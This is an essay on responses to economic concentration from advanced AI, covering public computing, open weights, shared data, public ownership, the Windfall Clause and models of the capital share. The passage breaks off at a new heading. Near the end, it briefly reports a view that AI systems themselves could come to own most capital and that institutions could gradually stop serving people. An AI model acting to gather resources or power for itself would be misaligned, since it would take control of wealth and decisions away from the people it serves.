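# Public goods and commons as responses to extreme economic concentration from advanced AI

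## Concentration, public goods, commons and redistribution: what the terms mean

Public goods and commons are resources that many people can use without buying them from a single owner. Economists and political theorists have long written about examples such as street lighting, fisheries and scientific knowledge. More recently, writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have proposed public goods and commons as a response to the worry that a few firms will own the systems that produce much of the economy's output, and that most of the income will go to those firms' shareholders. The familiar government response is to let the market set incomes, then tax the winners and pay everyone else. The alternative is to share the resources themselves earlier, by building public computing centres, publishing trained models, pooling data or taking public stakes in the companies.

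### Market share, wealth and power over decisions

Concentration in AI may mean that a few firms hold most of a market, that a few households hold most of the wealth, or that a few people decide what gets built and who may use it. These often occur together, but a policy can reduce one without changing the others.

For market share, the best available figure concerns an input. Compute is the processing capacity, mostly specialised chips, that developers use to train and run AI models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. It counts chips from five manufacturers and converts them all into equivalents of one Nvidia chip, the H100, by their peak speed. The count misses some chips, and peak speed is only a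 rough guide to useful work. It is also a count of owners, rather like a register of who owns farmland, which leaves open who does the farming. Google, for one, divides its chips between its own AI laboratory, its other businesses and outside customers who rent them. Epoch AI thinks that most AI compute probably does not go to the leading laboratories at all, though their share may grow a good deal within a few years. (These are the laboratories that build frontier models, meaning models at or near the highest capability available at the time.)

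The data on wealth are better, at least for the United States. Beren (2026) reports in *The Top 1% Now Hold 32.5% of U.S. Household Wealth*, using Federal Reserve data, that the richest 1% of American households held 32.5% of household wealth in the second quarter of 2026, the highest share since the series began in 1989. The bottom half held 2.3%. The richest 1% also owned about 51% of equities and funds, which is more relevant here because AI profits reach households largely through shares. The group's net worth was $55.0 trillion in the first quarter of 2026, up from $49.8 trillion a year earlier, not adjusted for inflation, according to FRED's *Net Worth Held by the Top 1% (99th to 100th Wealth Percentiles)*.

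The 32.5% share is best treated as the starting point for any AI-driven concentration, because AI can't account for all of it. The economist Emmanuel Saez, quoted in The Spokesman-Review's *Surging stock market, Trump policies boost wealth for top 1%*, attributes the current spike mainly to the stock market boom. But in Thomas Piketty's data, the top share began to climb in the 1970s, and household wealth also includes homes and shares in non-AI industries.

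Power over decisions has no agreed unit. The closest thing to a figure is in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, which reports that cloud partners own virtually all of the compute capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic use. These two leading developers decide how their models behave but depend on other companies for the machines that run them. Whether this dependence gives the cloud companies real influence over those decisions depends on the contracts. Wealth can also turn into political power. In an email to the news outlet Stateline, quoted by The Spokesman-Review, Piketty wrote that accumulating wealth is easy where the very rich capture the state and pay little tax, but that politics can reverse quickly.

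Market share, wealth and decision-making power can be concentrated to different degrees. Suppose one company sells nine-tenths of all AI services, and ten million pension savers own it in equal parts. The market is highly concentrated, but the wealth is widely spread and a board makes the decisions. Or suppose twenty companies compete fiercely, but the same few families own all of them. A competition authority might not object, but the wealth would still be concentrated in those families.

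Economic rent is income above what is needed to keep a resource in its present use. If a data centre would stay open for $1 billion a year but earns $3 billion because it lacks competitors, $2 billion of that is rent. The capital share is the part of national income that goes to owners of capital rather than to workers. Stronger competition can shrink rents, but it may not stop the capital share from rising, because even a perfectly competitive AI industry might replace a great deal of paid work.

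### Public goods and commons

Economists classify goods by whether they are excludable and whether they are rival. A good is excludable if someone can keep people from using it at reasonable cost, and rival if one person's use leaves less for others. The framework goes back to Paul Samuelson's 1954 theory of public expenditure, which Vincent and Elinor Ostrom developed into a table of four types. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong et al., 2026), a United Nations University study for the Asian Development Bank, reproduces the table. Private goods, such as food and cars, are both excludable and rival. Club goods, such as streaming services, are excludable but not rival, since an extra viewer takes nothing from the others. Common-pool resources, such as fish stocks and groundwater, are rival, but it is hard to keep people from using them. Public goods, such as street lighting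 and knowledge, are neither excludable nor rival. The Ostroms stressed that both traits vary by degree. For example, a toll road is a club good when traffic is light but becomes closer to a private good at rush hour.

The tests for a public good concern the good itself, not who supplies it. Free software is a public good even if volunteers write it, while a cinema is not one even if a city runs it. By "public service", people often mean what policy writers call a public option, a publicly provided service offered alongside private ones, free or at a set price. Governments pay for so many public goods because of free-riding. If nobody can charge for a good, most people will wait for somebody else to fund it.

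A commons is a resource that a community shares and governs by its own rules. A fishery that anyone may fish without limit is a common-pool resource but not a commons. It becomes one if the fishermen set and police their own catch limits. Elinor Ostrom became known for identifying the design principles of commons that last. Enclosure is the opposite process, in which a shared resource becomes one whose owner can exclude others.

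### Sorting the parts of an AI system

AI as a whole fits none of these categories because its parts fall into different ones. A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts. They are non-rival because anyone who holds the file containing them can copy it without loss. The developer decides whether they are excludable. A company that keeps the file on its own servers and sells access by subscription is providing a club good. An open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, is close to a pure public good. The developer can hardly take it back once copies are out, but can keep the next version private.

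Running a trained model to answer requests, which is called inference, however, uses chips and electricity, which are private goods on both tests. Free weights therefore do not make a model free to use. Tshilidzi Marwala, the rector of the United Nations University, writes in his foreword to the study by Stinckwich and colleagues that a system can carry an open licence and still be out of reach for most people, because the data, computing infrastructure and expertise are elsewhere. A public computing centre changes who rations the chips, but they remain private goods. If the centre gives time away, it will soon have a queue, and somebody must decide whether the hours go to a hospital, a start-up or a doctoral student.

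Data is non-rival, since training on a text does not use it up, but its holders can restrict access with passwords, licences and exclusive contracts, and many do. The Public AI Network (2024), a group that argues for public investment in AI, describes large firms scraping the open web while creators put up barriers and publishers negotiate exclusive deals with the same firms, which is enclosure in a fairly literal sense. *Dismantling AI capitalism* (Verdegem, 2022) describes a feedback loop in which more users yield more data, more data improves the service, and a better service attracts more users. Exclusive possession of data can therefore become a growing advantage, even though data is non-rival. Verdegem also counts specialist staff among the concentrated ingredients of AI; their working time is rival, although what they publish is not.

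Company shares are private goods, meaning they are rival and excludable, and they remain so when a government buys them. A public wealth fund is a publicly owned investment fund whose returns pay for dividends or public services. The public owns the fund's assets, but that doesn't make them public goods. In the AI supply chain, only model weights, data and published research can be public goods in the strict sense. Sharing a published model with one more person costs almost nothing, but someone has to pay for the chips and power for as long as people use them.

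The meaning of openness is also disputed. In 2024 the Open Source Initiative, a standards body, released a definition under which an AI system is open source only if its makers release the parameters, the code and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. A model released with only its parameters does not meet this definition. Stinckwich and colleagues prefer to treat openness as a matter of degree. They also report that the registry of the Digital Public Goods Alliance, a UN-backed body with a stricter public-interest standard, held only 241 verified entries at the start of 2026. Marwala writes that no AI system has received formal recognition.

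"Public AI" is a narrower term still, meaning AI infrastructure and models that are publicly funded, open to the public and accountable to it. The Public AI Network's criteria are access for free or at cost, ultimate control by the public, and lasting funding that keeps the results from private capture. A company's open-weight model may meet the access criterion, but it isn't under public control because the company alone decides what to train next. A ministry's model that only civil servants can use is publicly controlled but fails on access. Verdegem's related proposal puts less weight on the state and treats the commons as a different way to own and govern AI.

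### Before or after the market pays

Redistribution means taxes and transfers that change incomes after the market has paid them out. Predistribution means policies that change who owns or can use productive resources before the market pays out incomes. In *Here's How To Share AI's Future Wealth*, Saffron Huang of Anthropic and Sam Manning of the Centre for the Governance of AI illustrate the difference with two imagined futures. In the first, a few owners of automated production grow very rich and most people live on a universal basic income, an unconditional cash payment to every citizen. In the second, people already have devices, AI tools and the skills to use them when advanced AI arrives, and some run small businesses in which AI agents do most of the work. Huang and Manning prefer the second future, chiefly because they doubt that anyone will be able to tax the owners once wealth has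 concentrated. An earlier version of the idea is John Rawls's "property-owning democracy", a phrase he took from the economist James Meade.

The line between predistribution and redistribution is less clear than the definitions suggest. Huang and Manning acknowledge that a basic income could count as predistribution if it came early enough for people to spend it on technology and training before the disruption. Whether a payment counted as one or the other would then depend on when it arrived and how the recipient used it.

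A public stake in companies is harder to classify. Ownership changes early, because the state acquires the shares before most of the profits arrive. But if the fund pays a yearly dividend, citizens may see no difference between that and a basic income. The source of the fund's money also complicates the classification. Huang and Manning note that Norway taxes oil at 78% and puts the proceeds into its sovereign wealth fund. The tax takes income after the market has paid it, and the fund uses it to buy assets that earn income later. Huang and Manning also imagine a trucking company that gives up equity in return for permission to run driverless trucks, with some of the shares going to the drivers it replaces, which would compensate them with ownership.

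Taxes pay for public computing centres as well as cash transfers, so tax funding doesn't distinguish predistribution from redistribution. The distinction depends on whether the money provides people with an income or a resource, and how securely they then hold it. If a new government cancelled these policies overnight, recipients of a basic income would keep whatever they had saved but lose their next payment. Someone who had downloaded a model would still have the file, and someone with shares in her own name would still have the shares. But users of a public computing centre would lose their access at once, so predistribution can be as vulnerable to a budget vote as any transfer.

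The five proposals in the table differ on this. The last column gives the kind of concentration each would reduce most directly if it worked as intended.

| Proposal | What is shared | Who governs it | Concentration it targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public computing | Time on chips, which someone must ration | A public agency or a group of universities | Market share in compute; power over who can build models |
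| Public models | A trained model, usually with a free or at-cost service to run it | A public body answerable to voters or users | Power over decisions; market share in AI services |
| Open weights | Copies of the trained parameters | The developer until release, then each user for their own copy | Market share of firms that sell access to models |
| Shared data | Collections of text, images, records or research results | A community under its own rules, a trust or a public body | Market share that rests on exclusive data; power over how data is used |
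| Public ownership | Company shares and the returns on them | A public wealth fund, or citizens with shares in their own names | Ownership of wealth; power over decisions only if the holders have votes and use them |

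## The argument for acting before wealth concentrates

Huang and Manning think it is a mistake for governments to leave taxes and transfers until later, because they may lose the power to tax in the meantime. The advantage of waiting is that governments can see who became rich, rather than guess today who will own the most profitable AI systems in twenty years.

Their argument starts with who owns AI. Developers want AI that can do cognitive work in almost any industry, so income could shift from workers to the owners of AI systems across the economy at once. Even without mass unemployment, they suggest, the welfare state would probably lack the broad support it needs to fund itself if as few as 15% of people lost their jobs or took lower wages while the returns went to owners.

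The owners would then have the means to resist taxation. The Medici, the American robber barons and the large pharmaceutical companies all used their wealth to change the rules in their favour, and Huang and Manning expect the owners of advanced AI to be stronger than any of them. Everyone else would have less bargaining power. An employer who needs a large workforce has to compromise with it. Huang and Manning reverse the old American slogan to "no representation without taxation", because a government that depends on its citizens' taxes has to listen to them.

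The last premise is that legislators may not adopt income support on the necessary scale until labour markets collapse, by which time the recipients would be too weak to insist on adequate payments. A promise of later transfers is therefore unreliable, and people should acquire productive resources before the collapse.

The historical part of this argument is weaker than it looks. The United States had its robber barons, yet in the 1930s it adopted more progressive income taxes and Social Security, which *The Predistribution Solution* (Vogel and Malhotra, 2025) counts among the New Deal's redistributive measures. Huang and Manning had themselves already given counterexamples in *Predistribution over Redistribution*, an August 2024 essay from the Collective Intelligence Project. The US government broke up the Bell System, the American telephone monopoly, whose revenue peaked in the 1970s at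 under 2% of US output. The British Crown nationalised the East India Company even though it had private armies. The essay concedes that governments would probably do something similar to an AI company before its profits reached 1% of world output.

A state that can nationalise a company can presumably tax it, so the argument for acting early is stronger if it assumes that owners would capture the state rather than overpower it. They could capture it through lobbying, donations and the government's reliance on their services, well before their size alarmed anyone. The record of past monopolies isn't enough to tell whether AI would make capture easier than it was for earlier magnates.

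### Property-owning democracy and predistribution

Rawls contrasted property-owning democracy with welfare-state capitalism, in which the government guarantees a minimum standard of living but leaves most capital with a small class. He objected that this class would continue to dominate politics. In a property-owning democracy, capital and skills would be spread widely beforehand, so citizens could manage their own affairs and have roughly equal political influence. Huang and Manning write that Rawls ranked property-owning democracy above every other system he analysed. This slightly overstates his preference, because he also accepted a liberal form of socialism and thought the choice between the two should depend on each country's history and circumstances.

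The political scientist Jacob Hacker popularised the word "predistribution" in 2011. *The Predistribution Solution* (Vogel 2024) makes the fullest general case for such policies. Vogel argues that making employers pay fair wages is more just than letting them underpay workers and then compensating those workers with government payments, and that it preserves more of the workers' dignity. He considers predistribution more effective than redistribution because curbing a monopoly removes an inefficiency as well as an inequality, though some economists reply that taxes and transfers can reach the same distribution at a lower cost. He also thinks it is more feasible, because voters resist a policy less when it expands opportunities than when it takes from some to give to others. He concedes that powerful groups will fight any policy that shifts power away from them, and that a wealth tax would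 reduce inequality faster.

His best evidence is a study of the United States and 26 European countries from 1980 to 2017 by Thomas Blanchet, Lucas Chancel and Amory Gethin. They found that incomes before taxes and transfers explain why inequality grew so much more in the United States. The US government redistributed a larger share of national income to lower-income groups than any European government did. That is a good reason to care about pre-tax incomes. But their data could not separate the effects of schooling, health spending, labour law and financial regulation, and none of these is much like a public computing centre or a share in a technology company.

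### The Windfall Clause

Huang and Manning argue against the Windfall Clause, a binding promise by an AI firm to donate part of its profits if they ever become enormous (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020, *The Windfall Clause*). A firm that signs early does not know whether it will be the one to get rich, so the expected cost is low, and it may gain goodwill from employees, customers and governments. *The Windfall Clause* uses annual pre-tax profits of 1% of gross world product, the yearly output of the world economy, as an indicative threshold for a windfall. O'Keefe and colleagues consider such profits unlikely but not implausible.

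A shorter paper by O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), also titled *The Windfall Clause*, gives provisional rates. The rates work like income tax bands, except that the thresholds rise with the world economy. The table applies them to the paper's example, a firm that earns $5 trillion in 2060 when world output is $268 trillion, both in 2010 dollars.

| Profits as a share of gross world product | Rate on profits in this band | Example firm's profits in this band | Owed |
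|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | $268 billion | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $2,412 billion | $24.12 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $2,320 billion | $464 billion |
| Above 10% | 50% | $0 | $0 |
| Total | | $5,000 billion | $488.12 billion |

The firm would give away just under 10% of its profits. World output is now somewhat more than $100 trillion a year, so the 20% rate would begin at annual profits of more than $1 trillion, which no company has ever earned.

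The Collective Intelligence Project essay understates how much the Clause requires firms to give. It puts the obligation of a firm earning 10% of world output at about 1.81% of the firm's profits. Under the schedule above, the firm would owe 1.81% of world output, which is about 18% of its profits. The owners would still keep more than four-fifths of the profits, so the complaint that the Clause leaves concentration largely intact still holds.

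O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that taxing the windfall may be better overall than the Clause. They defend the Clause because someone promoting it has to persuade only individual firms, while a tax reformer needs a political majority. The donations could also cross borders, which is a serious advantage if AI displaces workers in countries with no AI companies to tax.

### Who would sign, and who would pay

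A firm that expects to win the race to build transformative AI has a reason not to sign a windfall clause. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) uses a game-theoretic model of the race to work out when firms would sign anyway. Each firm has a certain capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a firm down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability of avoiding a disaster that would leave every firm with nothing.

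Firms cut safety more when their "enmity" is higher. Enmity ranges from 0, if a firm considers a rival's victory as good as its own, to 1, if it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. When firms know one another's capabilities, the winner's safety equals its lead over the runner-up divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, safety is 0.4, which means a 60% chance of disaster.

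A pledge makes losing less bad, because part of the prize goes to causes the losers also value. If the winner must donate half the prize, and firms value a donated dollar at 80 cents, the effective enmity falls from 0.5 to about 0.28 and the winner's safety rises to 0.72.

Firms often gain from such a pledge. In the paper's central example, with two firms, each would agree to pledge the entire prize if it valued a donated dollar at roughly 60% or more of a dollar kept. Without a pledge, a firm's expected payoff is about 58% of the prize, because it may lose or the race may end in disaster. If both firms pledge everything, neither has a reason to cut safety and the risk of disaster falls to zero, so each receives whatever value it places on the donations. Firms become more willing to sign as the race gets more dangerous, for example when more competitors enter. Bova and colleagues also have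 the pledge take effect only if all competitors sign, which protects a signatory from a rival who stays out. Firms that later learn who is ahead would usually still prefer the Clause to nothing, although the leader would prefer a weaker one.

The model has no stage at which the winner decides whether to pay. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a firm with a windfall might be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings. So they have a good answer to the objection that nobody would sign, but Huang and Manning's objection is about what happens after firms sign.

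Even a firm without unusual power might escape its promise. *England & Wales & Windfalls*, a legal analysis its author set aside in 2023, warns that English courts would probably award too little in damages for a breach and in many situations could not order the firm to keep its promise. English judges also tend to read duties of good faith narrowly, so a developer might transfer the profitable system to another company in its group and put the money out of reach.

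*The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, which the same author wrote as a law student, proposes that the developer promise a special class of shares that the recipient cannot buy elsewhere, because a court is more likely to order the developer to hand those over. This brings the Clause some way towards its critics' position, since the recipient would own part of the company before any windfall arrived if the shares were issued at signing.

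### States that no longer need their citizens

Huang and Manning's point about taxation and representation is part of a wider worry that Jan Kulveit and colleagues named "gradual disempowerment" in 2025. Economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on people's work, taxes and cooperation. As AI systems replace those contributions, institutions could gradually stop serving human interests without any coup or rebellion. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine's essays on the "intelligence curse" compare income from AI with income from oil. Rulers who live on oil money can pay their soldiers and officials without bargaining with taxpayers, and many neglect the schools that would make their people more productive. AI could also free rulers from depending on taxpayers, and it might replace the soldiers and officials as well.

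Norway, the usual counterexample, grew rich on oil and remained a democracy, which shows that resource income need not ruin a state. But it had strong institutions before it had oil, so its history, if anything, supports the case for acting early.

One can also doubt that citizens' influence comes from paying taxes. Pensioners in rich democracies do little paid work, yet politicians court them because they vote in large numbers. If votes are enough, people without jobs could defend their benefits too. But pensioners live in societies where most other adults still work and officials depend on those workers. No modern state has had to do without nearly everyone's labour, so the claim that influence depends on tax payments remains a plausible extrapolation.

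If the argument is right, it matters who holds the shares. A government that owned the AI companies and paid everyone a dividend would need its citizens even less than before. If citizens held the shares in their own names and paid tax on the income, the government would again depend on them for at least part of its revenue.

### Could the owners take the resources back?

People powerful enough to block a tax could also block a public computing centre, have its budget cut, or buy shares from citizens who need cash. Acting early therefore helps only if these resources are harder to take away than a tax is to repeal.

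Getting started is also a problem. If politicians will not adopt a basic income before a crisis, it isn't clear why they would pay for chips and equity stakes before one. Manning himself says in *Sam Manning on Benefits Sharing in the Context of AI* (Frazier, Manning and Patja, 2024) that plans to share AI resources or models internationally will run against many other incentives. Chips are scarce, and countries with a technological lead want to keep it.

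Vogel argues that predistribution is less vulnerable to short-term reversals because it addresses the long-term causes of inequality. The American history that he and Malhotra recount fits this claim poorly. Under the New Deal, Congress strengthened unions and separated ordinary banking from riskier investment banking. After the war, opponents in the Senate used delaying tactics to block new labour legislation, and employers became more aggressive towards unions. The Reagan administration then changed labour rules in the employers' favour, and in 1999 Congress removed the barrier between the two kinds of banking. By contrast, Social Security, which is a transfer, expanded under Presidents Johnson and Nixon. Vogel blames the leaders who neglected predistribution after the war. That may be fair, but it also means that predistribution can weaken when its supporters neglect it.

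Three features make a resource harder to take away. The first is that many people already have copies, as they do of open-weight models. But those copies fall behind as newer models improve, so a government or company could weaken open models just by preventing new releases.

Individual legal title also protects people, since seizing shares from millions of named owners would usually mean compensation or a fight in court. But owners can sell their shares. In the early 1990s, many Russians sold their state-issued privatisation vouchers for very little, and insiders built up large holdings. A ban on early sales would prevent some of this, but it would make the shares less useful to anyone with rent to pay. The company could also move its AI business into another subsidiary, just as it might to escape the Windfall Clause, leaving citizens with shares in a firm that no longer owns that business.

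The third feature is a large constituency. Millions of people notice if their pension falls, but far fewer would notice if a computing centre for researchers lost a tenth of its budget. More would notice if schools, clinics and small businesses used it daily. A computing centre's chips also age, so a government that fails to replace them will get much the same result as if it had abolished the centre.

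By this standard, public computing is easier to reverse than a popular tax-funded pension, and the argument for acting early is weak in its case unless it gains many users. Open weights are very hard to revoke but lose value as they age. Shares in citizens' own names do best because they can grow with the industry, provided that the owners keep them and that they cover the companies that earn the profits.

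### The GI Bill and the people it left out

The main historical example in Huang and Manning's essay is the GI Bill, a 1944 American law that gave veterans of the Second World War access to education, home loans and business loans. They credit it with helping to create the largest middle class in American history. They also say that its loans, together with those of the Federal Housing Administration, generated trillions of dollars in household wealth from which the veterans' descendants still benefit. Their other examples are universal primary schooling and nineteenth-century land-grant colleges.

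The GI Bill does fit the timing argument in one way. Congress passed it before most of the soldiers came home, and later Congresses could not take back the degrees it paid for. It is harder to say how much of the postwar middle class it explains, since growth was fast and unions were strong in the same years. The state had also just needed the millions of beneficiaries to win a war, and the American Legion, a powerful veterans' organisation, campaigned for them. That agrees with Huang and Manning's view that governments look after people they depend on, but it is less reassuring for workers whom an automated economy no longer needs.

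Many Black veterans got little from the GI Bill. The law did not exclude them by name, but local officials, private banks and colleges decided who received the benefits. In his 2005 book *When Affirmative Action Was White*, the historian Ira Katznelson describes how officials in the South steered Black veterans towards unskilled work, how banks refused them mortgages the government was willing to guarantee, and how segregation left them too few college places. The Federal Housing Administration also generally declined to insure loans in Black neighbourhoods. Few women benefited directly, because the armed forces were overwhelmingly male.

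These exclusions lasted as long as the benefits did. A white veteran could leave his children a house that had risen in value, while a Black veteran turned away by the bank had no house to leave. A government that distributed AI shares or computing time through today's banks, universities and employers could repeat the pattern, and the protections that made the program hard to reverse would also make the exclusions hard to correct. A yearly transfer is easier to cut, but each new legislature can also add people the last one left out.

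## What economic models say shared resources can and cannot change

How far shared resources would spread the income from AI depends on how owners earn it. Economic models divide it into markups, rents on scarce inputs, and ordinary returns to capital.

A markup is the part of a price that a seller can charge above cost because customers have no good alternative. A scarcity rent appears when producers can't make enough of an input to meet demand. In AI, the usual examples are advanced chips and electricity connections. Even a hundred competing sellers could all earn this rent during a shortage. The ordinary return, called the normal return in Korinek and Lockwood's *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (2026), is what investors must expect to earn, allowing for risk, before they will invest. Suppose a robot replaces a worker and earns its owner just enough to justify buying it. Income that once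 went to the worker now goes to the owner, even though nobody is overcharging.

A public service sold at cost puts direct pressure on markups. If a company charges $20 for something that costs $12 to provide, including an ordinary return on investment, a public body offering an equally good service for $12 will force the company to cut its price or lose its customers.

Scarcity rents are harder to reduce. Suppose factories can make a million AI chips this year and would sell them all anyway. If a government buys 50,000 for a public computing centre, 950,000 are left for everyone else, and the other buyers bid up the price. The centre's users are better off, but the chip maker earns more rent than before. The purchase eases the shortage only if it adds supply, for example if a large advance order persuades a manufacturer to build another factory.

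Both policies would leave ordinary returns to capital in place. A public computing centre is capital, so the public owns the return on it and distributes that return as free or cheap computing time. But to share out a tenth of the economy's ordinary returns this way, the government would have to own about a tenth of the economy's capital.

We cannot work out from market shares how large each kind of income is. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of chokepoints in the AI supply chain, cites the economist Carl Shapiro's point that a market can become more concentrated simply because efficient firms win customers. The five companies that own most of the world's AI compute could be earning any mixture of the three kinds.

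### Cheap models, expensive chips

The risk of markups in AI comes largely from developers' cost structure. Korinek and Vipra (2024) explain in *Concentrating Intelligence* that a developer pays a large sum once to train a model and then relatively little to answer each request. The computing for Google's Gemini Ultra cost an estimated $130 million in 2023. A single model can edit prose, check code and plan holidays, so a large developer can spread the training cost over many industries.

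Spending on computing for leading models has roughly tripled every year. If training costs grow faster than the market, the market can support fewer developers. Suppose developers together earn $10 billion a year above their running costs, and staying at the frontier costs each of them $1 billion a year. The market can then support ten developers. If the earnings double every year while the cost triples, then after three years developers together earn $80 billion and each must spend $27 billion, so the market can support only two. Korinek and Vipra do not claim to know whether training costs or the market will grow faster.

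They compare the AI industry with the digital platforms of the early 2000s, many of which lost money for years before a few survivors began to earn monopoly profits. The comparison is imperfect because, unlike a social network, a chatbot is useful even if nobody else uses it, and not much better when others do. But a laboratory with the best AI model can use it to build the next one, an advantage the platforms lacked, so a small lead may grow.

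The market for AI models that Korinek and Vipra observed in November 2024 was nonetheless fiercely competitive. Fourteen months earlier, OpenAI's GPT-4 had been well ahead of every other model. By November 2024, sixteen laboratories had models that outperformed the original GPT-4, and OpenAI's best model had only a 57.7% chance of beating the fourth-ranked one in head-to-head comparisons rated by users. Many observers thought prices barely covered running costs. This is close to Bertrand competition, in which sellers of near-identical products undercut one another until the price falls to the cost of serving one more customer. The chip market was far more concentrated. By one bank's estimate, Nvidia controlled 98% of the market for graphics processors in data centres.

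A free public model would therefore have removed little markup from model prices in 2024, when competing companies barely covered their running costs. Its operators would probably have had to buy chips from the same dominant supplier as those companies. This evidence is nearly two years old, and prices could rise if weaker developers drop out. A public model may be more valuable as insurance against a later monopoly than as a way to lower prices during a price war.

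Korinek and Vipra make a strong theoretical case for giving trained models away. Copying a model costs almost nothing, so a developer can offer it free to everyone who would benefit even slightly. But a developer that charges nothing has to cover the cost of training some other way. Meta could afford to give away its Llama models because it makes its money from advertising, and a public body could use taxes. A developer with neither source of income might stop training new models if it had to match a price of zero, so the size of the benefit depends on how open models affect prices and investment in practice.

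Some of their other remedies would not need a public provider. Regulators could require companies to share certain data. They could also set common technical standards so that business customers can switch models easily, or apply the rule from electricity regulation that similar customers must pay similar prices.

### A worked comparison

In a hypothetical economy that produces 100 units of output a year, workers receive 20 and owners of capital receive 80, of which 20 is markup and 60 is ordinary return. The simplifying assumptions are that workers own no capital, everyone spends all they receive, the markup is the same share of every price, and no policy changes total output.

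If a public option removes the markup, all prices fall by a fifth. The workers' 20 now buys what 25 used to buy. The owners lose the 20 of markup, but their remaining 60 buys what 75 used to buy. They are only 5 worse off in real terms because, as the economy's biggest customers, they get most of the benefit of the lower prices.

A 30% tax on capital income of 80 raises 24 and leaves the owners with 56. A 30% public shareholding also brings in 24 if the companies pay out all their profits. The table gives each group's real income in units of output at the original prices.

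| Policy | Workers | Public budget | Private owners | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 0 | 80 | Owners run the companies and set prices |
| Public option that removes the markup | 25 | 0 | 75 | The public provider sets its own price and terms; customers choose whether to use it |
| 30% tax on capital income | 20 | 24 | 56 | The legislature sets the rate and spends the revenue; owners run the companies |
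| 30% public shareholding, received free | 20 | 24 | 56 | The legislature or a fund spends the dividends; the state also votes if its shares carry votes |
| Public option and 30% tax | 25 | 22.5 | 52.5 | The public provider and the legislature |

The public option gives workers 5 directly. The tax and the shareholding each raise nearly five times as much, but the legislature could give that revenue to workers or spend it elsewhere. Combining the public option with the tax would leave workers with 47.5 if they received all the revenue.

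The example understates the benefit of the public option in one respect, because it holds output fixed. Markups discourage people from using services they value at more than the cost of providing them, so removing markups should make the economy somewhat larger. The example also overstates the benefit of the shareholding, because it assumes the state gets the shares for nothing. If capital sells for ten times its yearly income, 30% of it costs 240. A government that borrows 240 at 10% interest owes 24 a year, the same amount the shares are expected to earn, so it gains nothing unless profits turn out higher than the market expected.

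Now suppose machines do all the work, so wages fall to zero and owners receive the whole 100. Removing the markup would still lower prices by a fifth, but only the owners would have money to spend. A free service would give other people something, though someone would have to pay for the machines that run it. A 30% tax on the owners' income would raise 30.

### When machines replace most labour

In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel take up this extreme case. They start from the French economist Thomas Piketty's claim that, without strong redistribution, the rich grow ever richer relative to everyone else because they save more and earn higher returns. They think this claim was wrong about the past but will probably be right about a world of advanced AI and robotics.

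The disagreement about the past depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily firms can replace labour with capital. Suppose capital receives 40% of income and the amount of capital per worker doubles. In the standard textbook model, if the elasticity is 0.5, there are soon too few workers to use the added machines, and returns to capital fall so far that its share of income drops to 25%. If the elasticity is 2, returns fall only a little and the share rises to about 49%. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital has not been an easy substitute for labour, at least in the United States. Past accumulation by the rich therefore tended to raise wages. Trammell and Patel argue that once machines can do every job, this correction will stop and the capital share will approach 100%.

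After full automation, incomes would follow the ownership of capital. The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. It is 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and, by Trammell and Patel's estimate, well over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. If everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return, the Gini coefficient for income might settle at about 0.95. The highest national income Gini on record is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Trammell and Patel expect income inequality to keep rising, partly because small investors can't easily buy into private companies, whose share of American corporate capital has grown from 8% in 2000 to 19%.

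None of this requires a markup, which is the most serious limit on what cheap public services can do about inequality.

Taxing natural resource rents would not raise much either. Trammell and Patel report that these rents make up about 5% of world income, so a tax on them could raise no more than that. Unlike natural resources, the supply of chips can grow as manufacturers build more factories, but a heavy tax on chip profits might discourage them from building and prolong the shortage. Korinek and Lockwood warn against mistaking temporary scarcity for a fixed supply.

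Trammell and Patel therefore recommend a highly progressive tax on capital, which they want to be global because investors can move. If investors put all their new money into the lower-tax of two countries, that country would have twice as much capital as the other after roughly a decade at a 5% return, or after a year at the 100% return they think automation might allow. They also consider having the state own all the capital. They think this would not require central planning, because AI entrepreneurs could compete with one another on the state's behalf. In such a world, they think the main reason to keep private ownership would be to spread power.

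Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that the capital share could rise but doubts that it would reach 100%. Reaching 100% would require either that machines be perfect substitutes for people in every task, or that capital grow forever without its return falling too low to attract savers. Fast progress makes the second condition harder to meet because it makes last year's chips obsolete. If equipment loses 30% of its value each year and savers want 3% on top, every additional machine must earn 33% a year, however many there already are. Albrecht thinks the capital share could instead level off, perhaps at 70% or 80%.

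He also argues that workers would end up paying the capital tax. If savers insist on 5% after tax, a 30% tax means investments must earn about 7.1% before tax. Investors no longer fund projects that would have earned 6%, so workers have fewer machines to work with and their wages fall. In this benchmark, workers eventually lose even if the government gives them all the revenue, because their wages fall by more than the tax raises.

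That is a strong objection while most people live on wages, but it assumes that savers will refuse any return below 5%. If the very rich kept saving at almost any return, they would bear more of the tax themselves. In a fully automated economy, there would also be no wages left to cut. Albrecht's own forecast is also more favorable to public AI services than Trammell and Patel's, because people who still earn wages gain from lower prices.

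Other critics doubt that today's property rights would survive such a change. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, thinks all-powerful AI is incompatible with stable property law, according to Slashdot's *Stratechery Pushes Back on AI Capital Dystopia Predictions*. A co-author of the work on gradual disempowerment, commenting under Trammell and Patel's essay, expects AI systems themselves to end up with most of the capital, because they would understand new kinds of assets better than human investors would. If either is right, a public fund's shares would be no safer than those of billionaires.

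### The case for taxes

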